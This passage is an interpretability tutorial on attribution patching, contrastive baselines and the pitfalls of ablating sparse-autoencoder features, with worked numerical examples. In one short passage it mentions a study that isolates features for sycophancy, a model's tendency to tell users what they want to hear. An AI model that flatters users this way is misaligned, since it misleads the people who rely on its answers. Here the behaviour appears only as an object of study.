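Setting z′ to zero gives the earlier score. If z′ is the feature's activation on a second prompt, the method is called attribution patching. It approximates activation patching, in which researchers copy a value from one run of the model into another and measure how the output changes. Attribution patching takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass. The two prompts usually need the same number of tokens, so that each position in one has a counterpart in the other.

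Suppose the second prompt replaces Kobe Bryant with Larry Bird, who played in Boston, the capital of Massachusetts. M is the logit of "Sacramento" minus that of "Boston". The following numbers are invented. The California feature has an activation of 1.5 on the first prompt and zero on the second, so with a slope of 1 it scores 1.5. A feature for capitals has an activation of 4 on both prompts, so its score is zero whatever its slope.

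A Massachusetts feature has an activation of zero on the Bryant prompt and 1.2 on the Bird prompt. With a slope of −0.8, its score is (0 − 1.2) × (−0.8) = 0.96. This means that giving the feature its Bird value on the Bryant prompt should lower the preference for "Sacramento" by 0.96. With a reference value of zero, the feature's score would have been zero. The reference value therefore affects which features appear important, and choosing it well is a separate problem.

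A feature's score can also depend on which prompt supplies the gradient, because the slope can differ between the two prompts. Nanda mainly takes the gradient from the altered prompt and estimates how much of the original answer would return if one activation took its original value. Marks and colleagues take it from the original prompt and estimate how the output would change if one activation took its altered value. The sign of the score also varies between papers. Marks and colleagues multiply the slope by z′ − z to estimate the change in M, so for the same M, a feature that supports the answer has a negative score in their notation.

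### Where the method came from

Researchers multiplied activity by gradients long before anyone trained an SAE on a language model. Some did it to prune networks, which means removing unnecessary parts, and others did it to find which parts of an image had led a classifier to its decision.

In *Skeletonization* (1988), Mozer and Smolensky proposed measuring the relevance of each unit in a network and trimming the least relevant ones. They hoped this would help people understand networks as well as shrink them. Reed and Marks (1999) explain in *Neural Smithing* that relevance here means the network's error without the unit minus its error with the unit. To avoid testing every unit, Mozer and Smolensky imagined multiplying a unit's activity by a gate, where 1 leaves the activity unchanged and 0 removes it, and took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. By the chain rule, when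 the gate is 1, this derivative equals the unit's activity times its gradient. This is the score derived above, apart from its sign.

Optimal Brain Damage, a pruning method from 1990, used the curvature of the error instead of its slope, because training drives the average gradient towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues pointed out that positive and negative slopes can cancel in the average while remaining large on individual examples, so they went back to the slope, taking absolute values. The problem hardly arises for attribution on a single prompt, because there is no average over examples and training doesn't push the slope of a particular logit difference to zero.

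Molchanov and colleagues also compared their score with activation. They removed each of the 4,224 feature maps, or units, in an image network called VGG-16, one at a time, and measured the change in the network's error. Within layers, the rank correlation with this measured effect was 0.73 for the gradient-based score and 0.56 for mean activation. In another network, AlexNet trained on the ImageNet collection, the correlations were 0.58 and 0.09. Activation is therefore a weak guide in image networks as well as language models, although how weak varied a lot between networks. When the team ranked units from all of VGG-16's layers together, the gradient-based score had a correlation of only 0.14, but rescaling the scores within each layer raised it to 0.73. Comparing raw scores across layers can therefore be misleading, though this problem does not arise with a single SAE.

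Early saliency maps for images used the gradient alone to show how sensitive a classifier was to each pixel. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, report that multiplying the gradient by the pixel's value substantially improves these maps, and note that the product estimates the effect of setting the pixel to zero. They also proposed comparing each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input. Attribution patching later made a similar comparison, using a second prompt as the reference. *Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) includes the product of gradient and value among the scores for finding circuits, the parts of an image network that together perform a task.

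Nanda developed attribution patching at Anthropic in early 2022 as a fast approximation to activation patching in language models. Syed, Rager and Conmy, in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, extended it from components to the connections between them. They found it identified circuits better than existing automated methods, which ran the interventions instead of estimating their effects. In 2024 Marks and colleagues applied the method to SAE features throughout Pythia-70M, and Templeton and colleagues applied it to SAE features in Claude 3 Sonnet, using zero as the reference value.

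When Elimadi applied this method to two versions of GPT-2 Small, a shorter list of high-scoring features did not reliably mean a smaller circuit. The test sentences were of the form "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", where the answer is "Mary", and the reference values came from prompts with the two names swapped. In the first version, 1,612 features were active at the relevant positions. The 48 with the largest scores accounted for half of the total absolute attribution, and 343 accounted for 90%. Elimadi had trained the second version to resist small disturbances to its input, and there 276 features accounted for 90%. However, the smallest circuit that reproduced at least 85% of the behaviour was the same size in both versions. The second version had a smaller circuit only when the threshold was 90% or more.

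## What should the correct answer be compared with?

An attribution depends on the output measure M and the reference value, both of which the researcher chooses. Kramár and colleagues define a component's contribution as the change in a chosen metric when the component takes its value from a chosen second prompt. The same feature can drive the answer under one choice and have no effect under another.

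*Contrastive Projection* (2026), which compares a model's internal states on two prompts, cites the philosophers van Fraassen and Lipton for the idea that we explain why one thing happened rather than another. What counts as a good explanation depends on that alternative, called the foil. In an attribution, the baseline token is a foil for the answer, and the reference value is a foil for the feature's activation.

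### One word, three explanations

Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, gave GPT-2 the text "Can you stop the dog from", which it continued with "barking". They scored each word of the text by multiplying its embedding, the vector that represents it at the input, by a gradient. With the gradient of a single output, the highest score usually goes to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which rules out verbs without "-ing" but doesn't favour barking over crying or walking. The gradient of the difference between two outputs was more informative, showing that "dog" favoured "barking" over "crying" and that "stop" favoured "barking" over "walking".

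They then used sentences in which grammar determines which word should settle the choice. In "Many teenagers were helping themselves", for example, "teenagers" is the reason for "themselves" rather than "herself". Contrastive scores picked out such words better than scores for a single output, which did not always beat random scores. In a separate test, ten graduate students guessed which of two easily confused words GPT-2 had preferred. They were right 61.4% of the time without help, 64.0% with ordinary gradient scores and 65.6% with contrastive ones, so the practical gain was small.

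Yin and Neubig also grouped 10,000 possible foils by which words in the text separated them from the target. When the target was "black", one group was mostly other colours and another was mostly nationalities and places. Foils of the same kind therefore tend to share an explanation. If this holds for features too, the kind of baseline token should matter more than the exact token.

### Logits, margins and probabilities

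Suppose a "capitals" feature raises the logits of "Sacramento" and "Albany" by 2 each, and a California feature raises those of "Sacramento" and "Oakland" by 1.5 each. Neither affects any other token. These invented features score as follows on four output measures:

| Output measure | Capitals feature | California feature |
|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Sacramento" | 2 | 1.5 |
| Margin over the average logit | almost 2 | almost 1.5 |
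| Margin over "Albany" | 0 | 1.5 |
| Margin over "Oakland" | 2 | 0 |

The capitals feature scores 2 on the raw logit and 0 on the margin over Albany. It helps explain why the model names a capital at all, but not why it prefers this capital to another. With Oakland as the baseline, the question becomes why the model names the capital instead of another Californian city, and the California feature contributes nothing to the margin.

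With the raw logit, a feature that raises every logit equally gets a positive score, although it has no effect on the probabilities. The margins avoid this problem. Subtracting the average logit over the whole vocabulary also avoids it, and Templeton and colleagues mention this as an alternative to using a single baseline token. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) does the same by subtracting the average unembedding vector from the answer's. However, most of the vocabulary would make no sense at the end of the prompt, so a feature can score highly just by favouring city names over arbitrary tokens.

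Probability is also a comparison, because the probabilities of all tokens must add up to 1. If a feature raises the logit of token j by δⱼ, the slope of the logarithm of the answer's probability gives an attribution of

δ_answer − (p₁δ₁ + p₂δ₂ + p₃δ₃ + …),

where pⱼ is the probability of token j. The sum in brackets is the feature's average effect on all logits, with likely tokens counting for more. Suppose the model gives Sacramento 60%, Albany 10% and other tokens 30%. The capitals feature then scores 2 − 0.7 × 2 = 0.6. Actually removing it would reduce Sacramento's probability to about 21%, a fall of 1.07 in log-probability. The estimate is too low because the probabilities used as weights change along the way. Sacramento would still be six times as likely as Albany, so the logit difference would not change at all.

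The slope of the probability is the slope of the log-probability multiplied by the answer's probability. On a single prompt this multiplier is the same for every feature, so the two measures rank features identically. They can rank features differently when we average over prompts, because the slope of the probability gives little weight to prompts where the answer is very unlikely.

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Unlike raw probability, log-probability works well for unlikely answers, but it hardly rises further once the answer is the clear favourite. They recommend computing several measures and trusting the logit difference most when the measures give different results.

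The choice of comparison can change the results considerably. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) copied MLP outputs from one run of GPT-2 XL into another to study how the model recalls facts. The total effect at the last token of the subject was 4.33 times the effect at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 1.22 times when measured by logit difference.

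Measuring probability can also miss components that lower the correct answer's score. GPT-2 Small has two attention heads that do this to the right name in sentences like "John gave the bag to". In one experiment, the altered prompt had already reduced that name's probability to 3%, so no head could lower it by more than 3 percentage points. As a result, one of the two heads did not stand out. When the altered prompt used unrelated names, the probability was 0.05% and this measure missed both heads, but the logit difference still detected them.

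Evidence from another kind of attribution suggests that rankings by raw logit differ from rankings by loss more than rankings by margin do. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) ranks training examples, not features, by their influence on a model's output. On two image collections, its rankings by raw logit had Kendall correlations of 0.41 and 0.50 with its rankings by loss, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For rankings by "hard margin", presumably the correct answer's lead over its strongest rival, the correlations with loss were 0.75 and 0.94.

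### Choosing the baseline token

With some baseline tokens other than Albany, Templeton and colleagues found features on the Bryant prompt that were broadly related to trivia questions or geographical locations. They suspect that these features lead the model to name a city instead of continuing with something true but useless, such as "the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball". If the baseline were "the", the first word of that continuation, the attribution would partly explain why the model names a city at all. The trivia features may well affect that choice, but they don't explain why the model names Sacramento in particular.

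A feature for something the two answers have in common does not always cancel out. The real capitals feature in Claude 3 Sonnet was among the five with the largest ablation effects, even with Albany as the baseline, so it must favour Sacramento over Albany on this prompt, unlike the invented one. Later layers presumably combine it with the California feature to promote California's capital.

In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how much the choice of baseline token matters. For each of 12 wrong answers, they tried three other plausible baseline tokens. On average, 7.51 of the ten input tokens that contributed most were the same as with the original baseline. This fits the idea that similar baseline tokens share an explanation, but the sample is small, and rankings of SAE features might be less stable than rankings of input tokens.

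A logit difference can also rise because an intervention damages the model. Suppose Sacramento's logit is 5 higher than Boston's on the Bryant prompt, and 5 lower on the prompt about Larry Bird. If an intervention on the Bird prompt damages the model until the two logits are equal, the difference rises from −5 to 0. This looks like recovering half of the original preference for Sacramento, even though nothing has promoted Sacramento. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking each answer's logit or log-probability separately.

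### Zero or a second prompt

An attribution estimates the effect of a feature's presence when the reference value is zero, and the effect of the difference between two prompts when the reference value comes from a matched second prompt. In the second case, features that are equally active on both prompts cancel, whatever the output measure. This happens to the capitals feature in the invented comparison of Bryant and Bird. To study that feature, we could instead use a second prompt that asks for the largest city in the state where Bryant played. The features for Bryant, the Lakers and California should then mostly cancel, because all three are relevant to both prompts.

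Heimersheim and Nanda show how to compare one sentence with several others to learn different things about the model. Replacing "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in" shows where the model processes the landmark. Translating the sentence into Italian shows where the model represents the language. Changing "in the city of" to "in the country of" shows what determines which fact about the landmark the model recalls.

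Any text sets off a lot of processing that has little to do with the question. Nanda's *how to think about activation patching* lists examples for the sentence about John and Mary, such as recognising English, expecting a name next, and representing that "John" is a more common word than "Mary". Comparing with a matched prompt removes most of this, and using the logit difference removes whatever promotes names in general. But the experiment then can't show how the model recognises the task, only how it picks the right name once it is doing the task.

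The choice of which word to change can also affect which attention heads the method finds. In the same kind of sentence, Zhang and Nanda looked for three heads known to copy the right name to the output. They found at most one when they replaced the second "John", which repeats a name already mentioned, but almost every variant of the method found all three when they changed the two names at the start instead.

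*CircuitSteer* (2026) looks for connected groups of SAE features in Gemma 2 2B that are specific to a behaviour. One test used multiple-choice questions to find features specific to sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The method could no longer isolate these features when ordinary web text or Wikipedia articles replaced the contrasting multiple-choice questions. Results varied by behaviour, and the combined steering direction was more stable than the list of connections between features.

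The choice of comparison input mattered less in a protein model. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) compared four ways of altering protein sequences to find the circuit that detects repeats. The choice affected the circuit's size more than the mechanism it revealed. All the comparison inputs were altered versions of the original sequence, whereas web text differs from a multiple-choice question in almost every respect.

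Using zero as the reference value requires no second prompt, and *reward-lens* (2026), a software library for studying models that score text, recommends it when no suitable pair exists. Heimersheim and Nanda object that zero has no special meaning for most model components, and consider a component's average over many texts slightly more principled. This objection is weaker for SAE features, because most are inactive most of the time. For a feature that fires on nearly every token, the average may be the better reference value, because the attribution then measures the effect of the feature being more or less active than usual.

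### Same player, different question

A feature might affect the answer to the Bryant prompt only because it is relevant to Bryant in general. To test this, Templeton and colleagues kept the player but asked for his team's biggest rival instead. The expected next token was "Boston", as in the Boston Celtics.

The Kobe Bryant and Lakers features had the largest ablation effects, followed by features for sports rivalries, enemies and competitors. The California and Los Angeles features, which were among the top five when the question was about the state capital, now had little effect. This makes sense, because naming the rival requires identifying the team but not the state. The Lakers feature was useful for both questions, presumably as a step towards the state in one and the rival in the other.

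The check is good evidence that ablation measures more than relevance to the topic, but it uses only one pair of prompts. Templeton and colleagues also don't list a baseline token for the second prompt, so the output measure may have changed along with the question. A cleaner test would keep the type of comparison fixed, for instance by comparing Boston with another basketball city.

This check ranks the features on each prompt separately, so a feature that matters for both questions can appear in both lists. If the rival prompt had instead supplied the reference values for the capital prompt, the Bryant and Lakers features might have largely cancelled out.

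### Answers of several tokens

Many answers take more than one token. One option is to explain only the first token, as *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) does for words that the model splits into pieces. This fails when the answer and its rival start with the same token. If "San" is the first token of both "San Francisco" and "San Jose", the logit difference is zero, and so is every feature's score. Adding "San" to the prompt and comparing "Francisco" with "Jose" avoids the problem.

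Another option is to use the log-probability of the whole answer:

M = log p(y₁ | prompt) + log p(y₂ | prompt, y₁) + …

Here y₁ and y₂ are the answer's tokens, and each term is the log-probability of one token given everything before it. *DeltaTrace* (2026) uses this sum to explain a chosen part of a response while keeping its wording fixed. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) also uses it, and reports that compute grows roughly in proportion to the number of tokens explained. Both methods score input tokens, but we can also use the sum as M when scoring features. We can make it contrastive by subtracting the same sum for a rival answer, which takes a separate run because the two answers contain different tokens.

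Sometimes the researcher wants to explain a concept rather than a particular word. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) replaces the token's logit with the score of a linear probe and traces which features make the concept detectable in the residual stream. This explains why the probe can detect the concept, but not whether the model uses it.

### When the model gets it wrong

When a model answers wrongly, the natural output measure is the logit of the wrong token minus the logit of the right one. Features with positive scores then push towards the error. Yin and Neubig found that when GPT-2 chose a pronoun of the wrong gender, the cause was often a gender-neutral name in the text, or a name or pronoun of the other gender.

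Longer responses are harder to analyse, because the error has to be located first. Tan and colleagues collected failures by small Qwen3 models on four benchmarks and looked for the first token at which each response went wrong. Four language models proposed candidates, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. To be included, a failure needed an alternative token that put the response back on course when substituted, and the model had to prefer the wrong token by a logit difference of more than 1. Only 17% to 41% of the failures, depending on the benchmark, met these conditions. On three of the four benchmarks, the main obstacle was finding a suitable alternative. The method therefore applies only to errors that can be corrected by changing a single token.

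In the cases that Tan and colleagues could explain, the most common problem was that the model gave too little weight to a relevant part of the prompt. For example, one prompt prohibited commas, but the smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, wrote one. The word "commas" in the instruction didn't count against the comma in that model, though it clearly did in a version with 4 billion parameters. Many math errors remained unexplained, perhaps because the analysis treated each internal vector as a whole instead of breaking it into smaller parts.

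Errors of omission are hard to find with a reference value of zero. If the model gets the capital wrong because its California feature never fires, that feature won't appear on the list. A matched prompt that the model answers correctly can reveal the missing feature, as the Bird prompt did for the Massachusetts feature.

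## Does removing a feature show that it drove the answer?

Researchers judge attribution by how well it predicts the effects of ablation, so a flaw in ablation undermines both methods. Ablation is usually good evidence of what a feature did while it was present, but it is misleading in several situations.

### Ways to remove a feature

The kinds of ablation differ in the reference value that replaces the feature's activation. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the feature's average activation over a collection of texts, and resample ablation uses its activation on another text chosen at random. Researchers usually repeat resample ablation with several texts because the result can vary a lot between texts.

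The choice matters much more for an attention head or a whole layer than for most SAE features, which are usually inactive. If a feature fires on 1% of tokens, its average is close to zero and about 99 out of 100 random draws will be exactly zero, so the three ablations do nearly the same thing. Delisle and Tan also tried drawing only nonzero values at tokens where the feature fires. This keeps the feature active, so it tests whether the feature's exact strength matters, not the effect of removing it.

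In their ablations, Templeton and colleagues set one feature to zero at one token at a time. If the feature carries the same information at several tokens, later layers may still get it from the other tokens, so it can make sense to remove the feature from all of them at once. Researchers can also remove several different features in the same run.

### Inserting a feature

Removing a feature tests whether it is necessary for the answer. The opposite test adds the feature to a run where it is absent, to see whether it is enough to produce the answer. On the Larry Bird prompt, we could set the California feature to its activation from the Kobe Bryant prompt and check whether the model now prefers "Sacramento" to "Boston". If it did, that would show only that the feature is enough given the rest of the prompt. The Bird prompt already asks for a state capital, and adding the same feature to a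 run on a cake recipe would be unlikely to produce "Sacramento".

A good insertion test also checks that nothing else has changed. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* uses the RAVEL benchmark, which takes a sentence about the country Paris is in and inserts features from the same sentence with Tokyo in place of Paris. Ideally, the model then answers "Japan" but still gives the right language and continent for Paris.

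Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025), in *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, applied both tests to everything an SAE captures. They used the John and Mary sentences with GPT-2 Small, which prefers the right name by about 3.3 on average. To test whether the features suffice, they replaced the activity of selected attention heads with its SAE reconstruction and measured what fraction of the 3.3 remained. To test whether the features are necessary, they removed the reconstruction and kept only the heads' average activity plus the SAE's error.

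### Why the error has to stay

Replacing the internal vector with its SAE reconstruction discards the reconstruction error, which can change the output even if we don't remove any feature. Suppose the model scores one answer 2.5 higher than another. Using the reconstruction reduces this gap to 1.9, and then removing one feature reduces it to 1.6. Comparing 1.6 with 2.5 would give the feature an effect of 0.9, but 0.6 of that comes from losing the error and only 0.3 from removing the feature.

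There are two ways to avoid this mistake. One is to leave the reconstruction error in place and change only the feature, as Templeton and colleagues do. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* also does this when it removes groups of features, but when it removes single features, it compares a reconstruction that includes the feature with one that doesn't. This comparison isolates the feature just as well, but it measures the feature's effect in a model that already runs on an approximation. Leaving the error in place stays closer to the real model, but the error may contain some of the same information as the feature, which would make the feature look less important than the concept it represents.

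The necessity test that Makelov and colleagues propose measures this leftover information. If the error were useless for the task, average activity plus the error would leave the model no better off than average activity alone. Their score is

1 − |M_error − M_mean| / |M_original − M_mean|,

where M_error is the average logit difference with the error kept, and M_mean is the average logit difference without it. If M_original is 3.3, M_mean is 0.3 and M_error is 0.9, the score is 0.8. A fifth of the lost preference survives in the part of the activity that the features don't describe.

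### When either feature is enough

Suppose the Lakers feature and the Los Angeles feature both signal to later layers that the state is California. The table shows the model's preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" in three invented cases.

| Features left in place | Either is enough | Partial overlap | Both are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakers and Los Angeles | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Los Angeles only | 3 | 1.8 | 0 |
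| Lakers only | 3 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing both features lowers the preference by 3 in every case. If either feature is enough on its own, removing just one has no effect, and a researcher who tests features one at a time would conclude that neither matters. If they partially overlap, the single effects are 1.2 and 0.6, which add up to only 1.8. If the model needs both, each has an effect of 3, and adding them counts the same preference twice. The real Lakers and Los Angeles features were both among the five with the largest single effects in Claude 3 Sonnet, so they cannot have been fully redundant there.

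In the first case, adding one feature when both are absent restores the full preference, so insertion detects what single ablation misses. In the last case, insertion fails because neither feature has any effect without the other, but single ablation detects both. Running both tests is therefore much safer than running only one.

Joint ablation also works if we know which features to remove together, but there are too many combinations to try them all. With 200 active features, there are 19,900 pairs and about 1.3 million groups of three. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) describes a shortcut from other recent work, in which researchers remove the components already known to matter and look for others whose ablation effect has increased. This finds backups for a known component, but it doesn't help when two features are equally good backups for each other, because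 removing either one alone has too small an effect for it to be found first. Gradients can miss such pairs as well.

### When one concept has many features

Larger SAEs tend to divide concepts more finely. Templeton and colleagues found one "San Francisco" feature in their SAE with 1 million features, two in the SAE with 4 million, and eleven in the SAE with 34 million. If the concept raises the preference for an answer by 2.2 and eleven features share this equally, removing any one of them lowers it by only 0.2. With a threshold of 0.5, all eleven would count as prompt-associated, even though the concept drives the answer. Unlike with redundant features, the individual effects add up to the joint effect.

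Splitting may also explain why Templeton and colleagues usually had to push a feature beyond its natural range to get interesting results from steering. They suspect that related features are normally active together, so changing only one has little effect. Makelov and colleagues also observed that SAEs can split what people would consider one concept into many features, and reproduced this in toy models.

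The obvious remedy is to remove related features as a group. Researchers could group features with similar decoder directions or labels, but there is no clear cutoff, and removing a large enough group will change almost any answer. Makelov and colleagues avoid the problem by building features from known properties of the prompt. For the name "Mary", they average the activity over all prompts where Mary is the right answer and subtract the average over all prompts. This gives one direction per name and a useful standard to compare an SAE against. But the method requires knowing the relevant concepts in advance and can take a lot of work for each new task.

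### Later layers can compensate

Even if a concept has only one feature, later layers may partly make up for its removal. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) compares two measures of a layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's output adds to the answer's logit at the unembedding, with all other layers held fixed. The total effect is the change in the logit when researchers ablate the layer and let later layers respond. On 1,209 factual prompts in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model, the total effect was usually smaller than the direct effect, although one would expect it to be at least as large because ablation also deprives later layers of input.

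After an attention layer was ablated, a later attention layer often contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which tend to lower the logit of the model's top-ranked token, also lowered it less. These changes restored about 70% of the lost logit in the middle layers, where they were strongest.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same for single attention heads on ordinary text. If a head directly adds 0.5 to a logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the rest of the model has compensated for 0.3. This compensation was incomplete on average, but it varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, so multiplying every ablation result by a fixed factor would not correct for it.

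Some of the compensation comes from the normalisation before the unembedding, which divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head's output usually shortens the vector, so the model divides by a smaller number and scales up everything that remains. If the length falls by 2%, a logit of 15 rises by about 0.3. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that this offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect on average. The logit difference changes less, because a 2% change adds only 0.05 to a difference of 2.5.

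Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of what looks like repair after an ablation is already happening before it. Suppose one component adds 1 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7, for a net effect of 0.3. If we remove the first, the second has nothing to respond to, so the logit falls by 0.3 instead of 1, even though no backup has switched on.

They tested this idea on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters by having them judge whether statements were true. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for more than half of the preference for the right verdict. The team changed the activations of these neurons in steps, from their values on a true statement to their values on a matching false one or the reverse, and measured how much later components contributed at each step. The contributions of 68 of the 81 later components changed roughly along a straight line,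 whereas a backup that switches on should do nothing at first and then jump. Of those 68, 52 counteracted the main neurons. The result is good evidence for this mechanism on true-or-false questions, but the team selected components connected to words for truth and falsity and did not test longer answers.

Adjacent layers also interact in this way on ordinary text. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to partly reverse what the previous one added. When they removed the previous layer's contribution from the next layer's input, the next layer could instead add something similar to what was missing, especially early in the model. They suggest that each layer adds candidate features and the next layer removes the unsuitable ones. If so, some features in the residual stream would soon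 be removed anyway, and an ablation that finds they have no effect is correct.

None of these experiments removed SAE features. McGrath and colleagues say it is an open question whether features show the Hydra effect, and removing a single feature disturbs the model much less than removing a whole layer. The model likely compensates for removed features, since it does so for many other kinds of component, but the typical size of this compensation is unknown.

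Researchers can limit compensation by holding later components at their original values during the ablation. Holding all of them fixed leaves only the feature's direct effect, but a middle-layer feature probably has most of its effect through later components. Rushing and Nanda suggest freezing only the normalisation, or changing a component's output along chosen paths. They point out that incomplete compensation is tolerable when the aim is only to find the important components, because a few components matter far more than the rest. Compensation can still put a borderline component on the wrong side of the threshold for importance.

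None of these corrections settles whether a feature with a perfect backup drives the answer. The feature may produce the answer on the normal run while the backup does nothing. But if the feature is removed, the backup takes over and the preference stays the same, which suggests that the feature doesn't drive the answer. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that acts in the intact model or the one that would have taken over.

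### States the model never reaches

An ablation can also do damage by putting the model in an internal state that no text would produce. Setting the California feature to zero while the Bryant, Lakers and Los Angeles features stay active may do this. Each activation is normal on its own, but the combination may never occur otherwise, and the model was not trained to handle such combinations.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes the effects of deleting information from those of inserting misleading information, which it calls spoofing. To reduce spoofing, the method replaces a component's output with the constant that does the least damage on average over the task. No constant contains information about the particular prompt, so this deletes as much information as zero ablation. Any extra damage from zero ablation must therefore come from spoofing.

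On the sentences about John and Mary, the best constant did 11% as much damage as zero ablation, 18% as much as resample ablation and 33% as much as mean ablation for the median attention head or MLP in GPT-2 Small. Most of the importance measured by those three methods was therefore a side effect of the replacement value. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) also found zero ablation too aggressive, because more components had to stay in the model to preserve its performance.

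These figures probably overstate the problem for SAE features, because zero is a common value for them. Optimal ablation also has limits, since researchers have to optimise the constant separately for each component, and the result depends on the prompts they choose. Li and Janson acknowledge that even the best constant may distort what later layers compute somewhat.

Setting a feature to a value it naturally takes can also produce an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a geometric example. Suppose the model's natural states fill a disk of radius 1 centered at the origin. Copying the second coordinate of (0, 1) into (1, 0) produces (1, 1), which is outside the disk. The paper also reports that SAE reconstructions differ measurably from natural activity, so the reconstruction used as a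 baseline can be unnatural before anyone removes a feature.

Some of these shifts are harmless because later layers ignore them. Others can activate normally inactive pathways, so an experiment might produce the expected answer through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use. Grant and colleagues reduce the shift by adding a penalty for unnatural states when they train an intervention. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) points out that this penalty reduces the shift overall without targeting the harmful part.

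A simpler check is to measure how far the altered activity is from its usual range. *reward-lens* does this with the Mahalanobis distance, which accounts for how much the activity normally varies in each direction. It flags distances above 2, and treats a flagged result as probably spurious if the effect is at least a tenth of the original difference between the two runs. But a feature that drives the answer should also have a large effect, so effect size is weak evidence that a result is spurious. The threshold of 2 also needs calibrating, since ordinary points in a 1,000-dimensional bell-shaped distribution typically have a Mahalanobis distance of about 32.

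Researchers can also repeat the experiment with another reference value. Delisle and Tan did so because their feature rankings were unstable, which might have been caused by zeroing. The rankings were still unstable when they resampled at every token in GPT-2. Only 4% of the 50 top-ranked features reappeared in an SAE trained from another random starting point. The figure rose to 77.5% when they kept the dominant direction of the activity out of the SAE and added it back afterwards, which suggests that this direction was the main cause. Agreement between the two kinds of ablation is weaker evidence when a feature is rare, because most of its resampled values are zero.

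### Has the ablation just broken the model?

Removing many features at once can ruin the output for reasons unrelated to the question. A random control helps rule this out. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* used one on Gemma 2 2B, including on a task where each prompt assigns labels to groups of words. For example, "produce" and "smell" might together mean that the answer is "find". Nine features were active at the last token on nearly all examples. Removing them together, with the error kept in place, reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% on examples the model had originally answered correctly.

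They then removed nine other features with similar activation frequency and average strength, and repeated this 20 times with different sets. Accuracy stayed at 93.6% on average, so the number of features removed and how active they were cannot explain the damage.

Removing the selected features did more damage than removing the controls in all 12 combinations of four tasks and three types of SAE, but the size of the difference varied. In one case, accuracy was 95.7% after removing the selected features and 98.3% after removing the controls. Removing features as a group also doesn't show that every feature in it matters, as the study notes. One or two could cause most of the effect.

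Random controls cannot rule out that the selected features support language processing in general. Accuracy falls whether the model gives a sensible wrong answer or produces gibberish, so researchers should also read what it writes. When Templeton and colleagues pushed features to about 100 times their maximum activation, the model typically broke down, for instance by repeating one token forever. After an ablation on the Bryant prompt, researchers could check whether the model still names a city and still answers unrelated questions.

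Coherence checks can be too strict. A feature that helps the model answer factual questions may contribute to the answer "Sacramento" and also be necessary for many other answers. Removing it would fail the check, even though the feature does affect this answer. The check is therefore more useful for showing that an effect is specific than for ruling an effect out.

### What we can conclude

Suppose removing the California feature lowers the preference for "Sacramento" over "Albany" by 2, removing similarly active features lowers it by 0.1, and the model still names a capital. These results would be strong evidence that the feature drives the answer on this prompt, for the chosen baseline token and reference value. They would not show that the feature is enough to produce the answer, or that its label describes what later layers use it for. We also could not attribute a particular share of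 the preference to the feature, because another feature might be just as necessary.

If removing the feature changes nothing, we can conclude only that the preference doesn't depend on that feature alone at the tokens we tested. The same information might be available from another feature, another token or the SAE's error, or later layers might have compensated. Before calling the feature prompt-associated, a researcher should remove it at all its tokens together with closely related features, and activate it on a similar prompt where it is absent. If none of this changes the preference, the feature probably has little effect on the answer, although an unknown backup could still have compensated for its removal.

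## How well do gradient scores predict the effect of removing a feature?

On the two Claude 3 Sonnet prompts, gradient scores and ablation effects correlated at about 0.81. Most tests on other models and tasks have also favoured gradient scores, with one recent exception whose result depends on how the researchers calculated the scores.

A set of scores can be right about the order of the effects, their size or their sign. Suppose removing one feature lowers the logit difference by 2, removing a second lowers it by 1, and removing a third raises it by 0.5. If their scores are 0.8, 0.4 and −0.2, the order and signs are correct, but each score is 40% of the true effect. The correlation is still 1, because correlation ignores a constant factor. But a researcher who counts only scores above 0.5 would miss the second feature, even though its true effect is 1. Most of the tests remove the top-ranked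 features together and measure the damage, so they are mainly evidence about order.

### Knowledge neurons

Dai, Dong and colleagues made an early comparison of gradients with activation in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), using neurons instead of SAE features. They studied BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, on prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They scored MLP neurons at the blank with integrated gradients, using the probability of the correct answer as the output measure and 20 steps between zero and a neuron's actual activation.

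Each fact had several differently worded prompts. For each prompt, the team kept the neurons whose gradient score was at least a fifth of the maximum, then narrowed these to the ones that recurred across most of the wordings. This left about four of BERT's 36,864 MLP neurons per fact. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with activation in place of the gradient score, which also left about four.

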